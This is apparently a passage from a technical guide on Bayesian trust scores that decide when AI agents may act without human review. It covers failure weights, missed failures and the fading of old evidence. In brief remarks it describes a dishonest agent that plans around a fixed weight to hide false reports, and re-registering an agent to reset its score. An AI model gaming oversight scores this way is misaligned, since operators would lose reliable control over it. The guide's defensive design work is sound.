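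For a clean record and a claim that the failure rate is below q, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest at q, where the claim only just fails and is therefore hardest to refute. After n successes, Bayes's theorem gives

confidence = θ(1−ε)^n / [θ(1−ε)^n + (1−θ)(1−q)^n]

Suppose an operator wants to claim that an agent has at most one severe failure in 1,000 tasks, and the target is one in 10,000. An operator who is 90% sure beforehand that the agent meets the target needs 830 clean results for 95% confidence in the claim. One who is 50% sure needs 3,270, and one who is 10% sure needs 5,710. The uniform prior requires 2,994, so it is not especially cautious. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for the claim that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical method requires 275 million fatality-free miles. With a target 100 times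 stricter than the claim, 90% prior confidence in meeting the target lowers the requirement to 69 million miles, and 10% raises it to 476 million.

The method depends on whether the operator has good grounds for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately from the machine learning. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be permissions that keep it from deleting data or backups that make a deletion reversible. If the operator's only prior belief is about ε, the method gives no confidence in a failure rate below ε, however long the agent runs without failing. The method can also require more evidence than a uniform prior after a failure. In one comparison with a single fatality, it required 3.9 billion miles, while a uniform prior required 1.15 billion.

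The record must also show which failures were severe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can either brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should. The paper finds that a log that doesn't record which kind of failure occurred can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use it conservatively. An operator should likewise keep a separate pair of counts for severe failures, so that a lost database isn't counted the same way as a clumsy sentence.

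If the evidence doesn't support the full claim, the operator can make a smaller one. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certifying a new aircraft type requires only enough confidence to cover the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Clean flights in that period then support the next one, when the fleet is larger. An agent with 999 clean results has a probability of about 95% of completing its next 50 tasks without a failure. This supports using the agent for a short period and then reviewing its record, provided that the operator can survive a failure during that time.

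### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Some designers put the certainty into the score itself by using subjective logic, a system that Jøsang developed for reasoning with incomplete evidence. It turns r successes and s failures into an opinion, made up of belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and the base rate a:

b = r/(r+s+W), d = s/(r+s+W), u = W/(r+s+W)

Belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u) add up to 1. Their shared denominator is α+β, so with a uniform prior u = 2/(α+β). The trust score is b + au, so the base rate a sets how much of the uncertainty counts in the agent's favour.

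Schachter's publisher emails have a success count of 8 and a failure count of 4. Removing the starting counts leaves r = 7 and s = 3, so belief is 7/12, or 0.58, disbelief is 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.17. The score is 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.17, or 0.67, as before. In his other pair, Beta(9, 1) has an uncertainty of 0.20 and Beta(90, 10) has an uncertainty of 0.02.

The conversion makes it easy to tell an untested agent from a bad one. An agent with no results has an uncertainty of 1 and needs supervised practice, while one with high disbelief needs fixing or restricting. Subjective logic also has rules for merging opinions from several sources and for discounting advice from unreliable ones. *Can We Trust Subjective Logic for Information Fusion?* (Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues, 2014) reports serious problems with the merging rule and with the link between opinions and Beta distributions, but an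 operator with a single record per category doesn't need to merge opinions.

The opinion adds no evidence, because anyone who knows W and a can convert it back into the same two counts. The operator also can't tell from u what success rate the record supports. Schachter lets an agent act alone when its score is at least 0.85 and its uncertainty is at most 0.15. An agent with twelve successes and no failures meets both conditions, with an uncertainty of 0.14, but the lower bound on its success rate is only 0.79.

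Six successes and six failures give the same uncertainty as twelve successes, 0.14, because u depends only on the number of results. Wang and colleagues think certainty should fall when results conflict. They measure certainty as the area of the probability curve that lies above the flat line of Beta(1, 1), which is about 0.75 for the twelve successes and 0.48 for the even split. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018) distinguish "vacuity", or missing evidence, from "dissonance", or conflicting evidence. For an operator deciding whether an agent is reliable enough, the lower bound already reflects both. It is 0.79 for the twelve successes and about 0.3 for the even split.

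The uncertainty figure also depends on the starting weight. Schachter's code fixes W at 2, which is correct for Beta(1, 1). An operator who switched to Beta(5, 5) without changing the code would get an uncertainty of 0.2 instead of 1 for an agent with no results.

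## Decide how much more a failure should count

Many designers make a failure count for more than a success. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds w, the failure weight, to β, so w = 1 gives the plain count. Schachter counts a dismissed draft twice as heavily as one approved without edits, because he thinks a wrong action taken without review does more harm than an unnecessary request for approval. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, start from w = 3 in a system that scores how reliably agents report each other for breaking rules.

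### Where the score settles

Suppose an agent's true success rate, p, never changes. After n tasks it has about pn successes and (1−p)n failures. If the starting counts are α₀ and β₀, its score is about

(α₀ + pn) / (α₀ + β₀ + pn + w(1−p)n)

As n grows, the starting counts stop mattering and n cancels, which leaves

p / (p + w(1−p))

Nipu and colleagues prove that the expected counts lead to the same value when old evidence fades. Forgetting shrinks both counts by the same factor, so that factor cancels too. However, a score with forgetting keeps fluctuating around this value as new results arrive.

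The formula is easier to use with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Counting each failure w times divides those odds by w, so with w = 3 they become 3 to 1, and the score settles at 0.75.

| True success rate | Score with w = 1 | Score with w = 2 | Score with w = 3 | Score with w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
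| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

To meet a threshold, an agent needs true odds of success equal to the threshold's odds multiplied by w. A score of 0.85 has odds of 5.67 to 1, so with w = 2 the agent needs true odds of 11.33 to 1, or a success rate of 0.919. Ignoring partial credit for edited drafts, an agent can therefore fail about eight tasks in 100 and still meet Schachter's threshold of 0.85, compared with 15 if failures and successes counted equally.

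### How long a failure takes to undo

Suppose old evidence doesn't fade and the agent's score is m. The ratio of α to β is then m/(1−m). A failure adds w to β, so to restore the ratio the agent must add

w × m/(1−m)

to α. At a score of 0.9, that means nine successes with w = 1 and 18 with w = 2. At 0.99 it means 99 and 198.

The length of the record affects how far the score falls after a failure, but not how many successes it takes to recover. With w = 2, one failure lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.75 for Beta(9, 1) and from 0.90 to 0.88 for Beta(90, 10). Eighteen successes bring either score back to 0.90.

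This also explains why a weighted score settles below the true success rate. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time averages nine successes per failure. With w = 2, it would need 18 successes per failure to hold a score of 0.90, so its score falls to 0.82, where nine successes are enough to offset one failure.

Ye and Steinhardt worry that a dishonest agent can plan around any fixed weight. Their scores start at 2/3. With equal weights, an agent can stay above that score in the long run even if just under a third of its reports are false. Giving failures a weight of 3 lowers that limit to a seventh. Ye and Steinhardt therefore make each false report count more than the one before: 3 for the first, 6 for the second, 9 for the third. The total penalty grows with the square of the number of failures, while successes still add 1 each, so the score of any agent that keeps failing at a steady rate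 falls towards zero.

That may suit a system built to catch deliberate abuse, but it measures ordinary work poorly. Under the same rule, an agent that succeeds at 99% of its tasks would score about 0.86 after 1,000 tasks and 0.40 after 10,000, even though it is no less reliable.

### A weight or a higher threshold

An operator who wants to be stricter can also raise the threshold instead of counting failures more heavily. A result from machine learning shows that the two changes have the same effect in the long run.

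A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, often by estimating a probability and comparing it with a threshold. The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. A bank, for example, may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved that changing the number of negative examples in the training data can stand in for changing the threshold. If the classifier uses threshold t and the designer wants the decisions that threshold t* would give, the designer should multiply the number of negative examples by

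t*/(1−t*) × (1−t)/t

In a trust score, the failures are the negative examples and w is the multiplier. With t = 0.85 and t* = 0.919, the formula gives w = 2. Over a long record, Schachter's weight of 2 and threshold of 0.85 therefore admit the same agents as an unweighted count with a threshold of 0.919.

Schachter's argument about costs supports a strict threshold as well as it supports a weight, and an operator can calculate a threshold directly from the cost of a failure and the cost of a review. Elkan recommends leaving the data as they are and setting the threshold explicitly. One of his reasons, that reweighting does little for the standard learning methods he examined, doesn't carry over to trust scores. In a Bayesian classifier, for instance, reweighting changes only the estimated base rate, the overall share of positive cases. But a trust score is itself an estimated base rate, so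 a weight changes it a great deal.

The two approaches differ early in a record, because w multiplies the failures the operator has seen but not the starting failure count. From Beta(1, 1), an agent with no failures reaches a score of 0.85 after five successes and 0.919 after 11, whatever the weight. A failure weight therefore offers no protection against an agent that hasn't failed yet. If the plain count starts at Beta(1, ½) instead, the two approaches agree after every result.

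### What a weight gains and loses

The main objection to weighting is that the score is no longer a probability. With w = 3, an agent that scores 0.75 will fail about 10 of its next 100 tasks, but an operator who reads the score as the probability of success will expect 25 failures.

Schachter's own system has this problem. To decide whether to interrupt the user, it multiplies the harm a mistake would do by 1 minus the score and by the uncertainty. Schachter describes 1 minus the score as how likely the agent is to get the task wrong, but with w = 2 it is 18% for an agent that fails 10% of the time. The system therefore counts the harm of a failure twice, once in the weight and once in the estimate of harm.

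Weighting also makes the distribution look more certain than it should. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that giving a training example a high weight is like duplicating it. Similarly, a weight of 3 records each failure three times, which is the same mistake as counting 50 copies of one invoice separately. Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 0.9 succeeds at 90 of 100 tasks. With w = 3, its distribution goes from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(91, 31), which has a standard deviation of 0.04. But chance alone would typically move this score by about 0.06 over 100 tasks.

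The uncertainty figure from subjective logic, 2/(α+β), has the same flaw. If w = 2 and the user dismisses a new agent's first two drafts, the agent ends up at Beta(1, 5). Its uncertainty is then 0.33, as if the user had judged four drafts.

On the other hand, a weight is easy to explain. Someone who has never heard of a Beta distribution can understand that a rejected draft counts two points against an agent, whereas a threshold of 0.919 looks arbitrary. Schachter argues that people can't judge how far to trust the system unless they can see why it let an agent act or stopped it. A single weight also tightens every threshold at once, so that Schachter's thresholds of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60 correspond to true success rates of about 0.92, 0.86 and 0.75. Finally, a weight spreads out the scores of good agents. With w = 3, agents with success rates of 0.90 and 0.99 have scores 0.22 apart, rather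 than 0.09.

Weighting also demotes a failing agent sooner than plain counts do at the same threshold. If we take the expense-report counts in Schachter's table, Beta(48, 2), at face value, the agent could fail six times in a row with w = 1 and still score above 0.85. With w = 2, the fourth failure would take its score below 0.85. Raising the threshold also demotes the agent sooner, without any weighting. With plain counts and a threshold of 0.919, the same agent would be demoted after three failures.

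An operator can get most of these benefits and keep the record accurate by storing unweighted counts and applying the weight only when displaying the score, as α/(α + wβ). Forecasts and lower bounds can then use the unweighted counts. This formula also multiplies the starting failure count by w, so with w = 2 a new agent needs 11 straight successes instead of five to reach 0.85.

### How people weigh failures

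Schachter's second reason for his weight is that human trust takes many successes to build and one failure to erode. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) makes a similar case for reputation systems and cites evidence from eBay, where a seller's sales drop sharply after the first negative rating. But it adds that people sometimes gain and lose trust at similar rates.

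*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) tests whether a weighted Beta score can predict how much a person trusts a machine. It uses data from an earlier experiment in which 39 people supervised four simulated drones on a surveillance mission. Each participant steered the drones while checking images from the drones' cameras for threats. The drones also raised alerts, which were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Over about an hour, each participant completed 100 trials and rated their trust after each one.

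The model gives each person four numbers: a starting success count, a starting failure count, the amount each correct detection adds to α, and the amount each wrong one adds to β. The mean of the resulting distribution is the predicted trust rating. Guo and Yang predicted each participant's ratings in turn, using data from the other 38 to set initial expectations for the four numbers. They then gave the model the participant's own ratings for the first ten trials and for every tenth trial after that.

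The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models, which Guo and Yang adapted to use the same record of the drones' performance, had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. Some of the accuracy came from the participants' own ratings. The error fell to 0.059 when the model received a rating every second trial, and rose to 0.085 when it received one only every 25 trials.

For most participants, failures had a larger weight than successes. But people varied, and Guo and Yang sorted them into three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust in line with the drones' record, and their trust gradually settled. The trust of "oscillators" rose and fell in ways the model predicted poorly, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. The study also assumed that the drones' ability stayed constant and that people learned at once whether a detection was right, and neither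 assumption is safe for an office agent.

The study is good evidence about human trust, but it doesn't show which weights an operator should use for an agent. The model's accuracy measures how well it predicts the trust people reported, and those reports may have been too harsh or too generous. In one illustration, Guo and Yang set the failure weight at 50 and the success weight at 20. Only the ratio matters in the long run, so a person with these weights would end up with a trust of 0.78 in a drone that is right 90% of the time. An operator who copied the ratio would copy that underestimate too. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) has the same limitation. In its simulation, trust falls about three times as easily as it rises, in line with a ratio from research on human trust.

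A heavy weight on failures can also encourage people to replace an agent's identity, if they are able to. *Manipulation-resistant reputation* warns that the harsher the loss, the stronger the incentive to abandon a damaged identity and start again. With w = 3, an agent with nine successes and four failures has a score of 0.43, while a new agent starts at 0.50. A developer could raise the score by registering the same agent under another name.

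### Correcting for unnoticed failures

One statistical reason to give failures extra weight is that some are never recorded. If reviewers notice only a fraction d of an agent's failures and approve the rest, each recorded failure stands for about 1/d real ones, so a weight of 1/d roughly corrects the failure count.

For example, if an agent fails at 100 of 1,000 tasks and its reviewers notice half of the failures, the record contains 950 successes and 50 failures, for a score of 0.95. Counting each recorded failure twice (w = 2) lowers the score to 950/1,050, or 0.905, which is close to the true 0.90 but slightly too high because the 50 missed failures are still counted as successes. An operator can remove them by also subtracting 1/d − 1 from α for each recorded failure, which gives exactly 900/1,000. Correcting β alone works well only when failures are rare. If the agent failed half the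 time, the weighted score would be 0.60 instead of 0.50.

To estimate d, an operator has to recheck a random sample of approved work more carefully than the first reviewer did. The estimate may soon be out of date. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, the refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% within a session. If reviewers caught an agent's ordinary failures at those rates, the right weight for a failure would rise from 6 to 20.

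A weight of 1/d also magnifies random variation in the number of failures caught. If reviewers catch a fifth of all failures on average and have recorded two, the estimate is ten. They could easily have caught none or four, which would have made the estimate zero or 20. Adding ten to β counts all ten failures as observed, although only two were.

The correction has no effect on an agent with no recorded failures, since any weight times zero is zero. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time and reviewers notice one failure in five. Each task then has a 1% chance of producing a recorded failure, so there is a 37% chance that 100 tasks will produce none. In that case, the operator would see a score of 0.99 with any weight when deciding whether to let the agent work alone.

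Applying d to the bound is safer than applying it to the count, as with the automatic grader that misses half of all severe failures. If reviewers notice a fifth of failures, 100 results with none recorded support a lower bound of about 0.85, rather than the 0.97 they would support if reviewers noticed every failure.

Detecting more failures, as Schachter did by measuring edits, is even better. An operator who improves detection should lower any weight meant to make up for missed failures, or the score will correct for them twice.

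### Weights for severity

Some failures matter more than others, so an operator might add 1 to β for a clumsy sentence, 5 for a wrong price and 100 for a lost database. The score then mixes how often the agent fails with how much harm it does. An agent that writes something clumsy in 10% of its emails would settle at 0.90, and one that gets the price wrong in 2% of its emails would settle at 0.91. The first agent needs a style guide and the second shouldn't be quoting prices, but the operator couldn't tell that from their scores.

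In SAFEFLOW, Li and colleagues weight each operation by what was at stake, whether the agent succeeded or committed a violation. The weight rises exponentially with the sensitivity of the information involved. This avoids the downward bias that comes from giving failures extra weight, so the score of an agent with the same success rate at every level of sensitivity will settle at that rate.

But weighting operations by sensitivity also lets an agent earn trust quickly from a handful of sensitive ones. The paper doesn't specify how large the weights should be. If the most sensitive operations had a weight of 10, five successes would take the counts from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(51, 1), for a score of 0.981, which is above the paper's example threshold of 0.98. With plain counts, five successes give 0.86. Scaling the weights so that they average 1 would keep the total closer to the number of operations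 observed, though a few heavily weighted results could still dominate the score.

Routine successes aren't a good test of whether a severe failure will happen again, however heavily that failure is weighted. If losing a database adds 100 to β, an agent with a score of 0.90 needs 900 successes to return to that score. At 200 successful support tickets a day, it would get there in less than a week without using a database. Counting severe failures separately prevents the agent from regaining permission to delete data by sorting tickets.

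## Make old evidence lose weight

In a plain count, a success from last spring adds as much to α as one from this morning. An operator might want the older result to count for less because the agent or its work may have changed since then, which is why Jøsang and Ismail introduced their forgetting factor. For example, if a provider replaces the model in June, the results from May come from a different agent.

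An operator might also discount old results because nobody has checked the agent lately. An agent that last wrote to a publisher six months ago may be as good as ever, but the operator has no recent evidence of it. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, argues that agents shouldn't be able to build up a record of good performance and use it to claim authority much later. *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2004) raises a similar concern about devices that relay each other's messages, since a device could build up a good reputation and then suddenly exploit it.

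These two concerns need different rules. Fading old evidence whenever a new result arrives helps when a busy agent gets worse, but evidence in an unused category never fades because no new results arrive there. Fading evidence only in unused categories doesn't help when a busy agent gets worse.

| Rule | Weight of a past result | Effect on an unused category |
|---|---|---|
| Fading per result | λ^k after k later results | None |
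| Fading by the clock | 2^(−t/h) at age t, with half-life h | Evidence keeps fading |
| Idle decay | λ^j after j idle periods | Evidence fades after a waiting time |
| Sliding window | 1 for the last τ results, 0 for the rest | None |
| Hard expiry | 1 up to age T, then 0 | Evidence disappears at age T |

All of these rules discard evidence. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) point out in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* that discounting the past is a mistake if the success rate is fixed.

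### Fading with each result

Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old evidence by λ each time a new result arrives, then add the new result. If the starting counts are α₀ and β₀, and x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the update is

α ← α₀ + λ(α − α₀) + x

β ← β₀ + λ(β − β₀) + (1 − x)

With λ = 1 nothing fades, and with λ = 0 only the latest result counts. The program still stores just two numbers per category.

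ElSalamouny and colleagues give an example with λ = 0.5, in which an agent starts at Beta(1, 1), succeeds five times and then fails. After the five successes, the evidence of success is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 31/16. That makes α about 2.94, while β is still 1, so the score is 0.75. The failure halves the evidence of success to 31/32 and adds 1 to β. Now α is 63/32 and β is 2, so the score is just under 0.50. Without fading, the score would have been 0.86 after the five successes and 0.75 after the failure.

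So one failure cancels five successes. With λ = 0.5, the newest result has a weight of 1, while the weights of all the earlier results add up to less than 1. Such a low λ makes sense only if the agent can change completely from one task to the next.

The same sum shows how much evidence a fading score can hold. In a long record, the newest result has weight 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. Call the total M:

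M = 1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + …

Multiplying by λ gives the same series without its first term, so λM = M − 1, and therefore

M = 1/(1−λ)

This is the memory length, which is 2 for λ = 0.5, 10 for λ = 0.9 and 100 for λ = 0.99. After only n results, the total evidence is (1−λ^n)/(1−λ), so with λ = 0.9 it is 6.5 after ten results. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same update to model how agents change their opinions, notes that this total depends only on the number of updates. A hundred failures leave as much evidence as a hundred successes, provided that each result adds 1.

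The limit on α+β is the memory length plus the starting counts. From Beta(1, 1) with λ = 0.9, α+β approaches 12. (ElSalamouny and colleagues give the limit as ten, omitting the starting counts that their own formula includes.) An agent that never fails therefore approaches Beta(11, 1), and the lower bound on its success rate never rises above 0.76, even after 100,000 successes.

### Fading by the clock

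An operator can also fade evidence according to its age. The half-life h is the time in which a result loses half its weight. After a time t, the evidence of success shrinks to

α ← α₀ + (α − α₀) × 2^(−t/h)

and the evidence of failure shrinks in the same way. New results then add to the counts as usual.

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, use this rule in Cairn, a service where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they work with. Cairn's half-life is only three days. If a tool receives ten perfect ratings and then none, the mean of its distribution falls from 0.92 to 0.86 in three days and to 0.75 in a week. Cairn also pulls scores towards 0.5 when there is little evidence, so the score it reports after a week is 0.60.

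Whether evidence fades with each new result or with each day matters most when some categories are much busier than others. Suppose an agent sorts 50 support tickets a day and writes two publisher emails a week. If evidence fades per result with λ = 0.99, both categories can hold the equivalent of 100 results. The agent sorts 100 tickets in two days but takes almost a year to write 100 emails, and much of the evidence about its emails will be many months old.

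With a half-life of 30 days, evidence in both categories fades at the same speed. Each category holds about 43 days' worth of results, which is more than 2,000 tickets but only 12 emails. An operator who mainly worries about a change on a particular date, such as a switch to a new model, has good reason to fade evidence by the clock. Fading it per result makes more sense if the agent changes mainly through its work, for example by learning from corrections.

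When evidence fades by the clock, the score changes even when nothing happens, so a system also needs a rule for when to recalculate it. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running language-model agents, halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days. It calculates this each time it reads the fact and never overwrites the original value. An operator who stores dated results and calculates the score on demand can likewise change the half-life later without losing anything. Cairn also fades scores when it reads them, but saves the faded counts only when the next rating arrives. Chard and colleagues found that when a program relies on a saved copy, the value it uses stays the same for a while and then jumps.

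### Idle decay, windows and expiry dates

Idle decay applies only to categories without new results. Buchegger and Le Boudec fade old evidence with each observation, and also multiply both counts by the same factor whenever a timer runs out with nothing new to record. This lets a device with a bad record recover even if other devices refuse to deal with it, leaving it no chance to improve its record by behaving well.

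Raj and Kalyani (2017), in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, propose a similar rule for bandit problems, which are repeated choices between options with unknown success rates, such as several versions of an advertisement. An earlier method faded evidence only for the option it had just tried. Raj and Kalyani object that if a neglected option improves, this method may never detect the improvement. They fade the evidence for every option at every step. The estimate for a neglected option then becomes more uncertain, which makes their algorithm more likely to try that option again.

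For an agent's trust score, more uncertainty usually has the opposite effect, since it leads the operator to let the agent do less alone. The operator still gets fresh evidence if the agent keeps doing some supervised work. Without that work, the evidence can stop, as it did in a simulation where Chard and colleagues sent tasks only to agents with a good enough score and enough evidence behind it. Agents with low scores received no tasks and therefore no new ratings, so the system identified almost none of those that always answered wrongly. Its detection score was 0.07, where 1 is perfect, compared with 1.00 when it chose agents at random.

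A sliding window keeps the last τ results at full weight and drops the rest:

α = α₀ + successes among the last τ results

β = β₀ + failures among the last τ results

A sliding window is easy to explain, but the program has to store the results in order, and the score can jump when an old result drops out. Suppose an agent starts at Beta(1, 1) and has 99 successes and one failure in a window of 100. If the failure is the oldest result, one more success removes it and halves the estimated failure rate, from 2/102 to 1/102, although the agent has done nothing unusual. With λ = 0.99, which has the same memory length, a failure that old would still have about 37% of its original weight and would keep fading gradually.

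The limit can also be a length of time. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), a guide to a common method for bandit problems, suggests ignoring every observation made more than a set number of periods ago. Under this rule, called hard expiry, a 60-day limit means that a success counts in full on day 60 and not at all on day 61, and a category returns to its starting counts after 61 days without use. Hard expiry is reasonable when evidence becomes irrelevant on a known date, such as the end of a contract. For most other evidence the limit is arbitrary, because agents and their work seldom change on a 60-day schedule.

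### What evidence should fade towards

Some of these designs multiply α and β, including the starting counts, by the same factor. Others fade only the evidence and leave the starting counts alone. The difference is small at first but becomes large once most of the evidence has faded. The table shows both methods for an agent that started at Beta(1, 1) and has reached Beta(90, 10). The last column shows a third method, which multiplies the score itself.

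| Share remaining | Both counts multiplied | Evidence fades towards Beta(1, 1) | Score multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Beta(90, 10), score 0.90 | Beta(90, 10), score 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | Beta(45, 5), score 0.90 | Beta(45.5, 5.5), score 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 10% | Beta(9, 1), score 0.90 | Beta(9.9, 1.9), score 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 1% | Beta(0.9, 0.1), score 0.90 | Beta(1.9, 1.1), score 0.63 | 0.01 |

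Multiplying both counts by the same factor leaves the mean m unchanged, because the factor cancels in α/(α+β). The variance rises, because it equals

m(1−m)/(α+β+1)

and the denominator shrinks. Raj and Kalyani use this argument to show that their algorithm makes neglected options more uncertain without changing their estimated success rates. For their algorithm the result is only approximate, since it keeps the starting counts separate and they ignore those counts in the calculation. Johnson, whose agents vote on what enters a shared knowledge base, multiplies both counts in full during inactivity. He wants an idle agent to keep its expected reputation while the evidence behind it shrinks.

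This works while both counts are well above 1. The Beta density contains the factors p^(α−1) and (1−p)^(β−1), so it grows without limit near 0 when α is below 1, and near 1 when β is below 1. As evidence fades, the operator can become more confident that the agent is nearly perfect. Beta(90, 10) gives practically no probability to a success rate above 0.99, but Beta(9, 1) gives it 9%, and Beta(0.9, 0.1) gives it 62%.

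Johnson sets no minimum for the counts. His simulation uses a decay rate of about 1% per round, and at that rate an agent at Beta(1, 1) would reach Beta(0.1, 0.1) after 230 idle rounds. That distribution gives a 64% probability that the agent's success rate is above 0.99 or below 0.01. One success would then raise its score from 0.50 to 0.92, while a new agent's score would rise to 0.67. Johnson limits the damage by giving agents little voting power until they have taken part a minimum number of times.

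Fading towards the starting counts avoids this problem. When all the evidence has faded, the operator returns to the belief they held before seeing any results, which makes sense if the old results are no longer evidence about the agent. Fading this way also pulls good and bad agents' scores closer together. When *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* recalculated trust from its logs of negotiating language models, its measure of separation between trust scores was 0.30 without fading and 0.18 with λ = 0.5.

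But returning to the starting counts is not always safe. Suppose a category for publisher emails starts at Beta(15.3, 1.7), with a score of 0.90, because the operator borrowed evidence from other kinds of email. The agent gets 10 of its first 20 publisher emails right, and its score falls to 0.68. If nobody then uses the category for long enough, the score climbs back to 0.90 without any new successes, because the results that showed the borrowed evidence to be misleading have faded.

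*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* gives a rule that allows a different destination. In each period without a result, the counts become

α ← λα + (1−λ)α*

β ← λβ + (1−λ)β*

and so approach Beta(α*, β*), which need not be the distribution the category started from. The operator in this example could use the borrowed evidence at the start but let an idle category fade towards Beta(1, 1).

Even then, a bad score rises when the agent does nothing. An agent at Beta(3, 12) has a score of 0.20, and fading towards Beta(1, 1) brings it up to 0.50. Sato's draft contradicts itself by requiring both that a score never rise without new evidence and that a score below the baseline of 0.5 move up towards it. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, agents that Cairn had identified as bad drifted back into use, failed again and were caught again. Buchegger and Le Boudec consider this second chance an advantage,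 and the risk is usually acceptable if the agent returns to supervised work. But it is a poor way to treat an agent that deleted a database, because time alone doesn't fix whatever caused the deletion.

Sato also fades the score directly, halving its distance from 0.5 every 30 to 60 days, depending on which quality the score measures. With a 30-day half-life, a score of 0.90 would fall to 0.70 in 30 days, whether ten results or a thousand supported it. When the counts fade instead, the change in the score depends on how much evidence supported it. If half the evidence behind Beta(90, 10) fades, the score barely moves, because the equivalent of about 50 results remains.

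### When the score itself decays to zero

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, goes further and lets the score decay all the way to zero. Skills are add-ons that let an agent do things such as search the web or query a database, and many come from strangers. If a skill has the score T₀ at its last update, its score t days later is

T₀ × e^(−0.01t)

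Without an update, a skill's score halves about every 69 days. A score that starts at 0.85 falls to 0.35 after 90 days and to 0.14 after 180.

This would make little sense as an estimate of success. A score of 0.14 would mean expecting the skill to fail about six times in seven just because nobody has updated it. The formula treats a lack of information as a reason for distrust. A Beta score whose evidence fades towards Beta(1, 1) would instead return to 0.50, with wide uncertainty.

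Bhardwaj's score, though, combines information about a skill's origin, behaviour, reputation and history rather than measuring a success rate. The decay treats a long gap between updates as a warning sign, because neglected software can accumulate security holes. The rule is still crude, because a simple skill may need no updates, and the decay ignores how often people have used or tested the skill since its last update. A signed skill that starts at 0.85 also drops after about four months to the level Bhardwaj calls "unsigned", although its signature hasn't changed.

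An operator who thinks that neglect makes failure more likely can let the counts fade towards a prior with a lower mean. If unused integrations usually break, evidence could fade towards Beta(1, 3), which has a mean of 0.25. Past performance should support that choice. Letting the score decay to zero makes the most pessimistic assumption, that an agent left unused for long enough will always fail.

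### Schachter's rule for unused categories

Schachter uses idle decay. Once a day, his system multiplies both counts by 0.95 in any category that has had no update in the past week, but never lets either count fall below 1. This minimum prevents the distorted distributions that Johnson's rule can produce.

The agent's support-triage record, Beta(85, 8), shows how slowly this works. Its uncertainty, 2/(α+β), starts at 0.02 and exceeds Schachter's limit of 0.15 for acting alone once α+β falls below 13.3. After k steps, α+β is 93 × 0.95^k, which is 13.9 at step 37 and 13.2 at step 38. The agent therefore loses its right to act alone about 45 days after the category's last update, including the initial week. This happens only because its uncertainty has risen, as its trust score is still 0.91.

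Three steps later, β reaches its minimum of 1 while α is still about 10.4. The record now looks like nine successes and no failures, although the original included seven points of failure. After that, only α shrinks, so the score falls. It reaches 0.50 about 94 days after the last update, when both counts are back at 1. Fading only the evidence would have preserved the balance of successes and failures.

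The waiting time also depends on the length of the record. Beta(850, 80) has the same score but would take about 90 days to exceed the uncertainty limit. The longer wait is reasonable if evidence goes out of date gradually, but a long record does not make the score reliable if the provider has replaced the model.

Schachter credits the forgetting factor with catching such a change. After a model update, the quality of one agent's publisher emails fell, and within two weeks its trust had dropped so far that it could only write drafts. He says that without decay, the agent's history would have hidden the problem for months. But the rule he describes fades a category only when it receives no updates, so fading can't be why new failures outweighed old successes. If the category had received no updates, it would have faded just as quickly whatever the quality of the emails.

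Ordinary counting is a more likely explanation. Schachter adds 2 to β for each dismissed draft, so four dismissals in a row would take Beta(85, 8) to Beta(85, 16), with a score of 0.84, below the 0.85 an agent needs to act alone. He also separately raises uncertainty when the model changes, which may have contributed.

His worry about long histories is still justified. Starting from Beta(850, 80), the score would fall below 0.85 only after 36 dismissals in a row. To make the score respond sooner, he would have to fade old evidence in active categories too, either with each new result or as time passes.

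Schachter applies hard expiry to known patterns, such as a regular vendor's monthly invoice. He drops a pattern after 60 days without a recurrence, to stop agents relying on "stale habits" when circumstances may have changed.

The 60-day limit suits monthly invoices better than quarterly ones, which arrive about every 90 days, so any pattern would expire before the next invoice came. But each new monthly invoice restarts the 60 days, apparently even if the agent handles it without review. If the vendor's bank details changed, the agent could keep paying the wrong account every month without the pattern ever expiring. Counting the 60 days from the last time a person checked an invoice would prevent this.

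## Choose how fast evidence loses weight

An operator who fades old evidence in busy categories has to choose the forgetting factor λ. A lower λ makes the score reflect changes in the agent sooner, including a real decline, but also makes it fluctuate more when the agent hasn't changed.

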